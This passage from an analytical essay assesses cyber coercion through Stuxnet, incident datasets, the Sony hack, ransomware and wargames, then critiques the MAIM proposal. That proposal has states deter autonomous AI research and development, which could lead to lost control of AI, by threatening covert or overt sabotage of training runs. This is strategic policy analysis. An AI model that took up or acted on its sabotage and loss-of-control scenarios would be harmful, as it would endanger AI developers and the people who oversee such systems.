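Vićić and colleagues put the delay at less than a year, while Slayton's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017) puts it at under three months. At the rates the inspectors reported, three months of lost output would be 240 to 360 kilograms, or about 3 to 4 per cent of the stockpile Iran had by 2013.

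The cost of Stuxnet is also uncertain. In *A Cyber Disagreement* (2014), Lindsay and Kello debated whether Stuxnet showed that computers had transformed conflict. Lindsay cited a report that the Bush administration had authorised $300 million for joint covert projects against Iran's nuclear programme. Some of this money may have paid for other projects, but the figure leaves out the staff and equipment that the intelligence agencies already had.

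Slayton concludes that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran. Their main expense was intelligence. Engineers often pass on the knowledge needed to run an enrichment plant by word of mouth, so the attackers couldn't just copy it from a computer and needed human spies. Iran, by contrast, had neglected cheap precautions such as changing default passwords, and it paid nothing for the patches that outside experts produced.

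Stuxnet was expensive but not necessarily a failure. Slayton's *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) estimates that each side valued what was at stake at about a hundred times what it spent. Even a three-month delay to Iran's nuclear program might have been worth the money if it helped dissuade Israel from bombing.

Lucas Kello saw Stuxnet as evidence that states can now do serious harm without going to war. Lindsay replied that its makers feared discovery, so they only reduced the plant's efficiency when they might have caused a catastrophic breakdown. The production figures support Lindsay. In his earlier article *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), Lindsay argued that the complexity of such weapons slightly increases the power of strong states over weak ones.

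### Whether it changed Iran's mind

While Stuxnet remained hidden, it could not coerce Iran in the usual way, because Iran did not know it was under attack. Vićić and colleagues propose that hidden sabotage can coerce a government less directly, by making it think its project will probably fail anyway, whereas sanctions are tied to a demand that it give something up.

Their mathematical model leaves out physical damage to isolate this effect. Suppose a successful project is worth V = 100 to the target and continuing it will bring sanctions that cost S = 30. The target will give up if it thinks its chance of success is below S/V, or 30 per cent. Hidden sabotage divides the apparent chance, θ, by 1 + γ. If γ is 1, a project with a 50 per cent chance of success appears to have a 25 per cent chance, which is below the threshold, so the target gives up.

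The target knows that this might be happening. If it believes with probability p that its rival lacks the ability to carry out such sabotage, it will correct its estimate to:

pθ + (1 − p)(1 + γ)θ

With p = 0.8, the apparent 25 per cent chance of success becomes 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 50, or 30 per cent, which is just low enough to make giving up worthwhile. The sabotage can therefore lead the target to abandon projects whose true chance of success is as high as 50 per cent.

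This advantage shrinks as the target grows more suspicious. With p = 0.1, the sabotage works only on projects with a true chance of success below about 32 per cent. With p = 0, it gains nothing over sanctions alone. The saboteur still has to continue, because the target now assumes its results are better than they look and would become overconfident if the sabotage stopped.

The model slightly overstates the effect, because it leaves out that a disappointing result is itself a reason to suspect sabotage. If all true chances of success are equally likely at the start, allowing for this lowers the figure from 50 per cent to 45. The main conclusion still holds, and it makes this kind of sabotage a poor basis for an open threat, since announcing the capability would destroy the effect.

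Vićić and colleagues think Stuxnet may have worked this way. Iran seems to have become more willing to negotiate after the operation began, and in 2015 it agreed to limit its programme. They admit that nobody can know what would have happened otherwise. The timing is weak evidence, because Iran had already negotiated with Britain, France and Germany and suspended enrichment before the sabotage started. Sanctions also became much harsher in 2012, and Iran elected a new president in 2013. The government kept enlarging its uranium stockpile until then, which it probably would not have done if it had lost faith in its engineers.

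Once Iran knew about Stuxnet, it became quick to suspect sabotage. After a fire at Natanz in 2020, it accused Israel, whose defence minister, Benny Gantz, replied, "Not every event that happens in Iran is necessarily related to us." When a blackout hit the plant in 2021, Iran's foreign minister said that more advanced centrifuges would replace the old ones and strengthen Iran's position in the talks then under way. Israeli and American air strikes in June 2025 did far more physical damage than Stuxnet had, but immediately afterwards Iran still refused to stop enriching uranium. Governments often sound defiant while bargaining, so these statements are not conclusive, but neither the blackout nor the air strikes produced a quick concession.

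Iran seems to have learned more from Stuxnet than it conceded. It invested in defending its networks and attacking other people's, and Aanonsen reports that it used data-wiping malware of its own in 2012. Another Cato Institute publication describes intrusions beginning late that year that American intelligence linked to Iran, and suggests that Iran may still have wanted revenge for Stuxnet. Iran also had other reasons to retaliate, including sanctions. By the summer of 2013, several speakers at a cybersecurity conference in Tel Aviv considered Stuxnet a terrible mistake, according to Horovitz, in *Mutually assured cyber destruction?*

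### Speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer offers a general explanation for results like these. He classes hacking as subversion, in which attackers secretly turn a system against its owner, and argues that they have to choose between three things:

- **Speed** is how quickly an operation produces an effect, counted from when work on it begins.
- **Intensity** is how severe the effects are and how many targets they reach.
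- **Control** is how far the attackers command both the system and what happens as a result.

Attackers who improve the speed, intensity or control of a cyber operation tend to make the other two worse. When they hurry, they learn less about the target and make more mistakes. When they enter more systems, more victims have a chance to notice them. Careful control takes time and usually means limiting the spread of the damage. Maschmeyer calls this the subversive trilemma and argues that attackers can maximise at most two of the three.

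He tested the theory on Russia's conflict with Ukraine, where he identified five major disruptive cyber operations. Russia was a leading cyber power facing a much weaker opponent, so he expected the trilemma to constrain it less than it would most attackers.

Two of the best-known attacks hit Ukraine's power grid. On 23 December 2015, intruders took control of the systems at three electricity distribution companies and opened breakers at about 30 substations. *Cyberattack on Critical Infrastructure* (Park and Walstrom, 2017) reports that more than 200,000 consumers lost power, which was restored within hours. Almost a year later, another attack cut off one transmission substation in northern Kyiv for about an hour. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over both attacks. The attacks were serious technical achievements, but the blackouts were too short to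 put much pressure on a government already fighting a war.

Maschmeyer concluded that the trilemma had limited what Russia gained from its operations, and he developed the theory further in his book *Subversion* (2024). Jason Healey accepts that the trilemma describes the difficulties accurately but thinks it misses what cyber operations could do. In Aanonsen's summary, Healey argues that attackers can hit many systems at once, that repeated attacks can have a cumulative effect, and that states may have held back from their most harmful options. Healey expected that Russia might take greater risks after its full-scale invasion in 2022. That year's data-wiping attacks support his view only modestly, because they hit many organisations but did not decide the war.

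The theory is also hard to disprove. Maschmeyer says the trade-offs apply when everything else is equal, but a richer or more skilful attacker might improve on all three at once. In 2022 he added secrecy as a fourth factor, which is realistic but gives him another way to explain any disappointing operation.

His definition of speed is also a problem, because an attacker can do the slow work in advance. A group such as Volt Typhoon may spend years gaining access and could then act quickly in a crisis. For a government that wants to make a threat, the time between the decision to attack and the damage matters more than the time since the first intrusion.

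Even with this correction, the trilemma is a greater obstacle to coercion than to delay. Stuxnet's makers could work slowly because they had no deadline to enforce. A coercer has to be ready when the rival refuses, cause enough pain to matter, and be able to stop when the rival gives in.

### Spies, saboteurs and accidents

A state may also frighten a rival without meaning to threaten it. In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2016), the political scientist Ben Buchanan applied the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe, to cyber operations. He argued that a state wanting the option of a future cyberattack has to break into its rival's networks before it has decided whether to attack. States also break in for defensive reasons, such as learning what attacks a rival is preparing. A rival that discovers either kind of intrusion may assume that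 an attack is planned.

In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into American military computers. Officials suspected Iraq, but the intruders were two teenagers in California and one in Israel.

Such mistakes are more dangerous if attacking is easier than defending, because a state that finds an intruder then has more reason to strike first. According to a roundtable published by ISSF, a forum on security studies, most specialists have assumed that attacking is easier in cyberspace, but Slayton disagrees. Stuxnet was difficult to build, which supports her view, at least for attacks that damage machinery. Rovner cites research suggesting that victims are surprisingly tolerant of cyber operations. They might be less tolerant during a crisis, or if they found an intruder in a programme they considered vital.

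People also mistake accidents and minor crimes for foreign sabotage. During the American War of Independence, a petty criminal sabotaged British naval dockyards, and British officers became convinced they faced a large, well-directed gang. After a train derailment killed 151 people in India in 2016, the prime minister spoke of a conspiracy directed from Pakistan, but forensic tests ruled out explosives. Leaders may prefer to blame a foreign enemy because admitting to bad maintenance is more embarrassing.

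After several missile tests failed, North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, reportedly ordered an investigation into whether the United States was sabotaging them. Experts still disagree about whether the Americans seriously tried. Kim continued to honour his missile scientists in public and pressed on with the programme.

This uncertainty also makes it hard for a saboteur to reward compliance. Suppose Iran had agreed to a demand and the sabotage of its centrifuges had stopped. Up to a tenth of the machines might still have failed for ordinary reasons, and Iranian officials could easily have concluded that the attackers had broken their promise.

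## What the record of cyber coercion shows

Researchers who count cyber operations between states find very few that end in a concession. This could mean that cyber threats usually fail, that states seldom make them, or that the successful ones stay secret. The evidence can only partly distinguish between these explanations.

### Counting concessions

The best-known count is the Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset, which lists operations between pairs of rival states. Version 2.0 contains 433 incidents from 2000 to 2020, according to Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*, written by the dataset's maintainers. One incident may include many separate intrusions. The maintainers record each incident's attacker, target, method, severity and objective, using at least one news article and one technical report. They exclude ordinary crime and attacks by groups without state backing.

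Espionage makes up 61 per cent of the incidents and simple disruption 28 per cent. Only 10.7 per cent are degradation, the category for more serious damage. No incident scores above 6 on the researchers' severity scale, which runs from 1, for probing a network, to 10, for mass death.

*Cyber Strategy* (2018), a book by Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness, found that the target made an observable concession in 5.7 per cent of 192 cases, which is the source of the usual figure of about 6 per cent. The rate fell to 4.5 per cent in version 1.5 of the dataset, which had 266 incidents, and to 2.8 per cent in a later version. These percentages work out at about 11 concessions in the book and 12 in each of the two later versions, so the rate fell because the researchers added more than two hundred incidents and found almost no new concessions.

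Newsome (2018), in a review also titled *Cyber Strategy*, called the 5.7 per cent figure misleading because most of the attackers weren't trying to change anyone's behaviour. Valeriano (2018), in a talk about the book, described cyber operations as "a form of covert coercion", which would justify counting all of them. Newsome has the better argument, because a spy who copies files without making a demand isn't attempting coercion and so can't fail at it.

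Leaving out espionage raises the rate to at most 12 in about 168, or 7 per cent. The book found that only complex degradation attacks tended to win concessions. If all 12 concessions came from the 46 or so degradation incidents, at most about one in four of those succeeded. Even that rate may overstate the effect of cyber operations, because states usually combine them with diplomacy, sanctions or military pressure that could have produced the concession. It could also understate the effect, since some of the 46 attacks probably came with no demand.

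The percentages also depend on how researchers interpret motives. The University of Maryland's *Cyber Events Database Codebook* (2026), the guide to another dataset, lists four possible motives, none of which is coercion: protest, sabotage, espionage and financial gain. If a state shut down a rival's services to force a change of policy, a researcher would probably have to classify it as protest, which the codebook defines as disruption meant to send a political or social message. An intrusion like Volt Typhoon's, which could serve espionage or a later attack, is just as hard to classify.

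The record also depends on which incidents researchers include. The *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents*, from the European project EuRepoC, lists 3,416 incidents that began between 2000 and 2024, nearly eight times as many as the rivalry dataset. The rivalry dataset includes American operations only when somebody has publicly attributed them, so it probably misses many.

The most serious gap in the public record is secret successes. Governments are more likely to publicise the threats they reject than the ones they give in to, so the record probably omits more successes than failures. A dozen secret successes would double the number of concessions. But for a quarter of the operations other than espionage to have succeeded, about 40 more successful threats would have had to stay secret, which is possible but a lot to assume without evidence.

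Some attempts at cyber coercion have clearly failed. In 2022 Iran carried out destructive cyber attacks on Albania, which had hosted a conference with an exiled Iranian opposition group. Albania expelled Iran's diplomats and considered invoking NATO's mutual defence clause. An earlier Cato Institute analysis of operations from 2000 to 2016 found that cyber attacks neither provoked further cyber attacks nor deterred them.

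### The film about Kim Jong Un

The best candidate for successful cyber coercion is the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures. Hackers damaged the company's network, leaked confidential information and demanded that Sony not release *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to assassinate North Korea's leader. They also threatened violence against cinemas that showed it. The big cinema chains backed out and Sony cancelled the release. President Obama called this a mistake, and within days Sony released the film online and in some independent cinemas. The United States blamed North Korea, which denied responsibility.

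Valeriano, Jensen and Maness coded the attack on Sony as a failure because the company changed its behaviour, but not in the way North Korea had intended. Newsome objects that the distributors and Sony did give in, and that other producers became more worried about films that might upset governments. If North Korea mainly wanted to discourage future films of this kind, the attack may have at least partly succeeded. Counting it as a success would raise the book's success rate only from 5.7 to about 6.3 per cent.

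It is harder to say how much of this the hacking achieved. The cinema owners were afraid of a physical attack, and nobody had broken into their computers. The hack probably made the threat of an attack more alarming by showing that somebody hostile was willing to do real damage.

The leaks avoided one of the usual weaknesses of cyber threats. A company can repair the flaw that let an intruder in, but this doesn't undo the theft of its emails, so the hackers could keep threatening to publish more. A state could likewise use secrets obtained through espionage to blackmail a government, but this would work only if the secrets were embarrassing enough. Even at its most successful, the Sony attack delayed the release of a comedy, a much smaller concession than a change in government policy.

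### Why ransomware works better

Criminals routinely coerce people through networks, and the ransomware payments Healey reported for 2021 average roughly $334,000 per victim. Criminals' circumstances must suit coercion better than states' do.

A ransomware gang can undo much of the harm it causes, so a victim who pays can see the benefit at once. A state that has wrecked a rival's machines has nothing comparable to offer in exchange for concessions. It could lock the machines instead, but the rival government can often restore its systems without help, and it may prefer temporary disruption to a public surrender.

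Both sides also know how much money the gang wants and when the money has arrived, and they can haggle over the amount. A demand as vague as the one in Geneva is much harder to negotiate. A rival that changes a policy to comply can also reverse it later, which gives the coercer a reason to keep its access afterward.

Ransomware gangs need a reputation for restoring the files of victims who pay, because future victims will refuse if they expect to lose their files anyway. A gang can build this reputation under an invented name while its members stay anonymous. States have few chances to show that they keep such promises, because they deal with a small number of rivals over varied disputes. The demand itself also usually reveals which state is behind the attack.

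A gang also doesn't much care who pays, because it can attack thousands of companies and profit from the ones that give in. A state that wants a particular government to change a policy needs that government to yield, and the target's leaders will worry that yielding once will invite further demands.

### Hackers and fighters in Ukraine and Syria

War offers a different test because both sides already know who the enemy is and roughly what it wants. In *Invisible Digital Front*, Kostyuk and Zhukov (2017) studied whether cyber attacks affected the fighting between Ukraine and Russian-backed rebels that began in 2014. They collected reports of 1,841 cyber attacks and 26,289 violent events up to February 2016, keeping only events that more than one source had reported. Most of the cyber attacks were fairly simple, such as flooding websites with traffic or hijacking security cameras.

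They sorted the events into four daily counts, one for each side's fighters and one for each side's hackers. They then used a vector autoregression, a statistical model that predicts each day's counts from all four counts on the preceding days:

Yₜ = Σ BⱼYₜ₋ⱼ + GXₜ + μ₀ + μ₁t + eₜ

Y is the set of four counts on day t, and each B measures how well the counts from j days earlier predict it. X accounts for elections, ceasefires and holidays. The two μ terms account for a constant level and a steady trend, and e is whatever remains unexplained. If cyber attacks compelled the enemy to back down, the enemy's violence should have fallen in the days after the attacks surged. A rise in violence would have suggested that the attacks provoked it.

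The fighters clearly responded to each other. When rebel violence rose, government violence also rose and peaked about two days later. Over 30 days, changes in government attacks accounted for 12 per cent of the variation in rebel violence, and rebel attacks for 7 per cent of the variation in government violence. Cyber attacks accounted for no more than about 2 per cent of either. According to Kostyuk and Zhukov, the hacker groups didn't seem to respond even to each other.

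The same pattern appeared in Syria, in data on 682 cyber attacks and 9,282 acts of violence between 2011 and 2016. The Ukrainian result also held when the data on violence came only from Russian or only from Ukrainian news sources, and when different types of cyber attack were analyzed separately.

This is strong evidence about frequent, low-level attacks but weaker about rare, powerful ones, which have little influence on an average over thousands of events. The researchers couldn't match cyber attacks to places on the battlefield, so they may have missed local effects. They also couldn't test the 2008 war between Russia and Georgia, in which hackers disrupted government computer systems, because it lasted only five days.

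At least one group had tried to coerce. Eugene Dokukin, who led volunteer hackers called the Ukrainian Cyber Forces, said he attacked every day and would continue until the rebels laid down their arms. His group had little money and no real cooperation from Ukraine's security service. Russia had more resources and closer ties to its hackers, but some of the specialists whom Kostyuk and Zhukov interviewed doubted that it was seriously trying. Ukraine's networks relied heavily on Russian hardware and software, which Moscow could already use for spying, and it might have lost that access by attacking aggressively.

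### Russian attacks on civilians since 2022

Russia had far less reason to hold back after its full-scale invasion in February 2022. The Carnegie Endowment concluded later that year that Russia's disruptive cyber attacks may have helped the initial invasion a little but had since done negligible damage. The most important of these was probably an attack on the modems of Viasat, a satellite internet company. It plausibly disrupted Ukrainian communications at the front, though this remained unconfirmed.

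After the opening weeks, most Russian cyber attacks hit public services, energy companies and other civilian targets. In *Russia's Countervalue Cyber Approach*, Wilde (2024) argues that Russia wanted to wear down Ukrainians' will to resist, but that the attacks strengthened it and brought Ukraine more technical help from the West. He compares them with the bombing of cities. The political scientist Robert Pape studied more than thirty air campaigns and found that hurting civilians hardly ever coerced their governments, partly because it made people more angry than afraid. Surveys in the United States, Britain and Israel have found the same reaction to cyber attacks on civilians, and the attacks did not reduce voters' trust in the state to protect them.

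Wilde argues persuasively that the cyberattacks failed to break Ukrainian morale. It is harder to show that they strengthened it, because Ukrainians were also living through missile strikes and occupation, which gave them much stronger reasons to resist. The war is also limited as evidence about peacetime, when a long blackout might frighten people more than it does those already under bombardment.

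In late 2023 Russian military intelligence attacked Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile phone company. The attack cut service for days and apparently jeopardised Russia's long-held access to the company's networks. Wilde doubts that it did much for the war effort beyond letting the agency look busy.

Russia seems to have learned from this. Ukraine's cybersecurity agency found that Russian hackers first favoured destruction, then turned increasingly towards espionage and staying hidden, according to T4P's *Cyberspace as Another Front of War*. They remained at least as active. Registered incidents rose from 1,350 in 2021 to 4,315 in 2024, as The Gaze's *Ukraine's Cyber Resilience* reports, though better detection may explain some of the increase. Russia had strong reasons to harm Ukraine but still shifted back towards spying, which fits Rovner's thesis well.

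### The blackout in Caracas

On 3 January 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid on Caracas, and part of the city lost power. President Trump said the lights had gone out "due to a certain expertise that we have", and General Dan Caine, the top American military officer, said Cyber Command and other agencies had layered different effects to "create a pathway" for the raid, according to RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity*.

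Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026) reported that former officials and specialists saw signs of a military cyber operation. The New York Times then cited unnamed officials who said a cyberattack had caused the blackout, according to HSToday's *U.S. Officials Confirm Cyber Role in Caracas Blackout During Maduro Raid*. But Brumfield's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* cites photographs, videos and accounts showing serious physical damage to at least three substations. CyberScoop traced much of the "cyber blackout" story to Trump's remark, and noted that he later credited a "discombobulator". Cyber operations almost certainly played some part in the raid, but the public evidence doesn't show how much of the blackout they caused.

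Even if cyber operations caused the entire blackout, they served as brute force rather than coercion. The darkness helped soldiers reach Maduro, and nobody offered to restore power if he resigned. The United States had come much closer to coercion in the previous months, when it used ships to put pressure on Venezuela through a military build-up and the seizure of oil tankers.

The raid may still make later American threats more believable, because other governments now have some reason to think the United States can black out a capital when it wants to. But they can't tell whether hackers or explosives caused most of the blackout, and a government that suspects explosives will learn more about American air power than about the security of its own computers.

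### Why cyber attacks rarely escalate

Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan think cyber operations seldom lead to war for many of the same reasons they seldom coerce. The damage is usually limited, so the victim can wait. To retaliate with a cyber operation, the victim needs access to a suitable target, which may take months to obtain. Secrecy also lets both governments avoid a public confrontation.

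Jensen and Valeriano surveyed about a thousand adults in each of the United States, Russia and Israel for *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (Atlantic Council, 2019). Respondents advised one of two fictional nuclear powers in a territorial crisis. In some versions the crisis began with a cyber incident, and in some respondents could choose to respond with cyber operations. Escalation was the least popular approach in all three countries, chosen by 15.8 per cent of Russians, 9.9 per cent of Americans and 5.5 per cent of Israelis. Americans recommended a show of military force 110 times when they had no cyber options and 66 times when they did.

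Jensen and Valeriano concluded that cyber operations give governments a way out of a crisis but are "weak instruments of coercion". They saw the same pattern in June 2019, when Iran shot down an American drone and the United States responded with a limited cyber operation instead of air strikes. The Institute for Defense Analyses, where Fischerkeller works, replied that the research was not designed to show whether cyber operations calm a crisis. The objection is fair because adding choices to a list will draw some people away from the choices already on it, and the survey did not show how the other state would react.

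Escalation may not stay rare in a more serious crisis. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* pointed out in 2020 that there had been no military crisis between great powers for two decades, so the existing findings might not apply to one. Schneider (2026) argues that the risk depends largely on how the network is structured. If a nuclear command system relies on a few central points, an attack on them could give a government a reason to use its nuclear weapons deliberately. In complicated networks that serve several purposes, an attack could lead to accidental nuclear use.

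### Threats in wargames

Real events are especially poor evidence about deterrence, because successful deterrence leaves no event to observe. In June 2019 the New York Times reported that the United States had placed malware in Russia's power grid as a warning against interfering with American interests. Russian intelligence later carried out the SolarWinds intrusion, but the warning may never have been meant to cover espionage, and nobody knows which attacks, if any, Russia called off because of it.

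Wargames let researchers watch people make these decisions. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a game with 580 players in 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a nuclear power in a crisis with an equally strong neighbour. Some teams learned that they could secretly disable the neighbour's nuclear command system, some that the neighbour could do the same to theirs, some that both were true, and some were told neither.

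Most teams that had the capability used it. Among those not vulnerable to the same attack, 45 per cent used it in the first, milder crisis and 82 per cent in the second, after the neighbour had invaded. Among the vulnerable teams, 92 per cent used it in the second crisis, so fear of the same attack did not deter them. About 30 per cent of the teams without the capability included it in their plans anyway.

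A few teams tried to bargain. One planned to attack the command system, tell the neighbour and give it three hours to withdraw. But players most often said they used the capability to limit the neighbour's ability to launch nuclear weapons, which is brute force. Gartzke and Lindsay's argument would predict this, since secret access is more useful in a surprise attack than in a threat.

In the teams that had only the vulnerability, 60 per cent of players in the first crisis and 48 per cent in the second said that learning about it made them more restrained about using nuclear weapons. The cyber capability may have deterred some of them, but some held back because they doubted that their own weapons would still work. The researchers had also made the capability unrealistically powerful and told the vulnerable teams that it was unclear how to fix the problem. The game therefore removed the main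 weakness of a cyber threat, which is that the target can usually do something about it.

*Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) describes a game called Tantalus, in which players choose an action, hear any threats from their opponents, and can then change their minds before acting. This makes successful deterrence visible. Over 394 games with 1,090 players, threats were about as likely to stop a planned cyber operation as a planned conventional attack. Players nevertheless made far fewer threats against cyber operations, apparently because they thought such operations were inevitable. Booth and Reddie conclude that governments are neglecting an effective means of deterrence.

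That finding covers threats of every kind, including nuclear ones. Threats to retaliate *through* cyber operations changed fewer minds than nuclear threats did. Nuclear threats set a very high bar, so this doesn't mean that cyber threats never deter. Booth and Reddie infer that players believed their opponents could carry out the cyber attacks but feared them less. Outside a game, the target may also doubt that the attacker has any access.

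## The proposal to deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They argue that states will sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of the most powerful AI, and that expecting this will keep states from trying. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI. Cyber threats have won few concessions in the public record, and MAIM depends on a much larger one, because a government would have to give up, or at least postpone, a technology it thought could make it dominant.

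### Why a rival would not wait

The authors define superintelligence as AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They think a state that built it would endanger its rivals whether or not it kept control of the AI. A state that kept control could invent weapons faster than anyone else. Some of these weapons might let it overpower other countries in most disputes while leaving their nuclear deterrents intact. Others might find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or shoot down the missiles that survived a first strike. The authors call this second advantage a "strategic monopoly" because the rivals' fate would then depend on one government's will. If the state lost control, every country would be in danger, including its allies.

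Promises would not help much. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, doubt that an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would reassure Russia. This is another commitment problem, because even if the United States were sincere, nobody could make it keep the promise later.

Hendrycks and colleagues point out that fear of a rival's breakthrough has led people to consider extreme measures before. Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. But the United States attacked neither country, and both went on to build large arsenals, so these cases are better evidence that such measures are tempting than that states will take them.

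### Intelligence recursion

The proposal is meant above all to deter an "intelligence recursion", defined as "fully autonomous AI research and development". AI systems would design their successors with little human involvement, whereas in AI-assisted research people still direct the work.

In the podcast interview *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks gives the example of a company with about 200 researchers that might suddenly have 100,000 artificial ones, each working at 100 times human speed. That is nominally the labour of 10 million people, but progress would speed up by far less because the artificial researchers would have to share the computing power needed for experiments. Even a modest speed-up could turn a small lead into a large one. If a country is six months ahead when it starts a recursion that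 makes its research ten times as fast, it will have done the equivalent of another five years' work by the time its rival reaches the same starting point.

Hendrycks and Khoja also think a recursion is a likely way to lose control of AI, since people would supervise so little of the process. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to notice and disrupt it. If it took days, the threat of sabotage would be of little use.

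The proposal is not meant to stop all AI development. Hendrycks doubted that an AI with expert knowledge of viruses would lead one superpower to sabotage another, because both would want to keep it away from terrorists. The fairly narrow demand is therefore that a rival not hand AI research over to a huge fleet of AIs in a bid for dominance. In Schelling's terms, the threat is deterrence until that research begins and compellence afterwards.

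### Whether MAIM already exists

Hendrycks and Khoja think big AI projects are easy to disrupt. Their data centres hold billions of dollars' worth of hardware and give off so much heat that a state cannot easily put them underground. Most AI companies have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a state in a race would rather spend on AI. Hendrycks also thinks a secret national project is impossible, because the construction would be visible by satellite and people would notice if several hundred top researchers went missing.

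Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM the default condition because they see both a motive and the means for sabotage in place. They write that it "already describes the strategic picture AI superpowers find themselves in". But in the interview, also from March 2025, Hendrycks said he was describing where the world might be later, and that he did not think the idea was on China's radar.

He could be right on both counts about sabotage, since a state may be able to wreck a project without having thought of doing so. But deterrence works only on a government that expects the attack. In 2025 there was at most the vulnerability on which MAIM would depend.

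*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar regime, which it says "may be a default", and separates two ways of reaching it. States might escalate by actually sabotaging each other, or the threat of sabotage might be enough to make them restrain themselves. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* suggests the threat alone could be enough. Only restraint caused by the threat is deterrence. If states kept breaking each other's AI projects, AI development might also slow, but through brute force.

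MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence, despite the similar name. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, as Hendrycks and Khoja explain, a state threatens to disrupt a rival's AI project before it succeeds, so it deters mostly by denial.

### Up the ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues rank the possible responses by severity, starting with espionage. Successful espionage is known only to the government that conducts it. That government can reveal that it watches rival AI projects, which everyone assumes anyway, but it cannot name its sources without losing them. This is plainly intelligence work, and the more severe responses depend on it because a saboteur has to know which project to attack and when. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) notes that spies who can follow a project may also be able to steal from it, so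 the target may not see the espionage as monitoring. Stealing a finished model would be a fait accompli. One reader who defended the MAIM paper, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, said such a theft is arguably a form of maiming because it narrows the gap between the two states.

The next option is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers secretly degrade a project so that the finished AI performs badly. Hendrycks and colleagues compare it to Stuxnet. The developer may never learn that anyone caused the poor performance. A state could announce that it was willing to sabotage projects this way, but it would have to keep the details secret. Covert sabotage belongs to the intelligence contest as Rovner defines it, and it is also brute force. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), it would probably only delay a project, since developers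 can go back to an earlier saved version of the model.

In an overt cyberattack, the developer knows at once that someone has sabotaged its project, though it may not know who. The attacker can announce beforehand that it will respond to a recursion in this way, but it runs into the cyber commitment problem if it has to prove that it can. The attack is brute force if the state only wants to stop the project, and coercion if the state uses limited damage to bargain.

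A physical attack on a data centre would be public almost immediately, and if it came by missile the victim would probably know who had launched it. A state can also threaten such an attack openly, since the developer cannot patch a building against missiles or quickly move it. Physical attack is therefore much better suited to coercion, although carrying it out would be brute force rather than coercion. The proposal treats it as a last resort, and Hendrycks called such strikes "pretty needless". *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to other kinds of sabotage, deterrence would rest on this threat alone and become dangerously unstable.

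At the top are wider hostilities, including threats to things that have nothing to do with AI. Everybody would know about these, and a state could announce them in advance. The threat is almost purely coercive, because damage to a navy or an economy does not directly stop a training run. It helps only if the rival gives up the project to avoid further harm. This is a threat of war, and it no longer depends on a state's ability to sabotage AI.

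The methods that Hendrycks and colleagues prefer are therefore the hardest to use as threats. In the interview, Hendrycks wanted deterrents to be both credible and "minimally escalatory". Secret sabotage is less escalatory than missile strikes, but threats of it are less credible.

Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that if talks have failed to establish what a state will not tolerate, the state can use its early attacks to signal that a rival has crossed a line. But the rival has to recognise the attack as deliberate and connect it to its own conduct. Sabotage cannot send that message while it stays covert, so the state would have to begin with an overt cyberattack or privately admit responsibility.

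### Known readiness, hidden attacks

Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, meaning that both sides know about it and know that the other knows. They hope this will stop a government from misreading an attack and escalating needlessly. In the same part of the paper, they recommend that states improve their cyberattacks, partly because some leave few overt signs. Training a large AI is unpredictable even without interference, so a developer could mistake the damage for an ordinary failure, which would mean less diplomatic trouble for the attacker. In an appendix, they measure MAIM by the number of critical "zero-days", or undisclosed software flaws, which depend on secrecy.

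The two recommendations do not strictly contradict each other. States could make their general readiness known and keep each attack secret, much as everyone knows that governments spy. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage can deter a state no matter who poses it. This is right, though incomplete, for a threat of denial. A government that expects its project to fail has a reason not to fund it, even if it cannot tell which rival would be responsible.

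But it has to believe that the sabotage would work, and successful hidden attacks give it little evidence of that. Suppose 40 per cent of ambitious training runs fail for ordinary reasons and 70 per cent fail when a rival interferes. A developer that thinks it equally likely that a rival is or is not interfering then has a failure. The probability of interference is now:

0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.64

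In this example, whose numbers are invented, the saboteur has destroyed an expensive training run but raised the developer's suspicion only from 50 to 64 per cent. The developer may well try again, and it has learned nothing about what would make the attacks stop.

The calculation gives the same result if nobody attacked. A developer that knows its rival is ready to sabotage it will also think sabotage more likely than not after an ordinary failure. Common knowledge of readiness could therefore cause the kind of misreading it is meant to prevent, unless states also have a reliable way to tell an attack from an accident. Open attacks would reduce the confusion but give up the concealment that makes cyberattacks attractive.

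### Will states do it, and should they?

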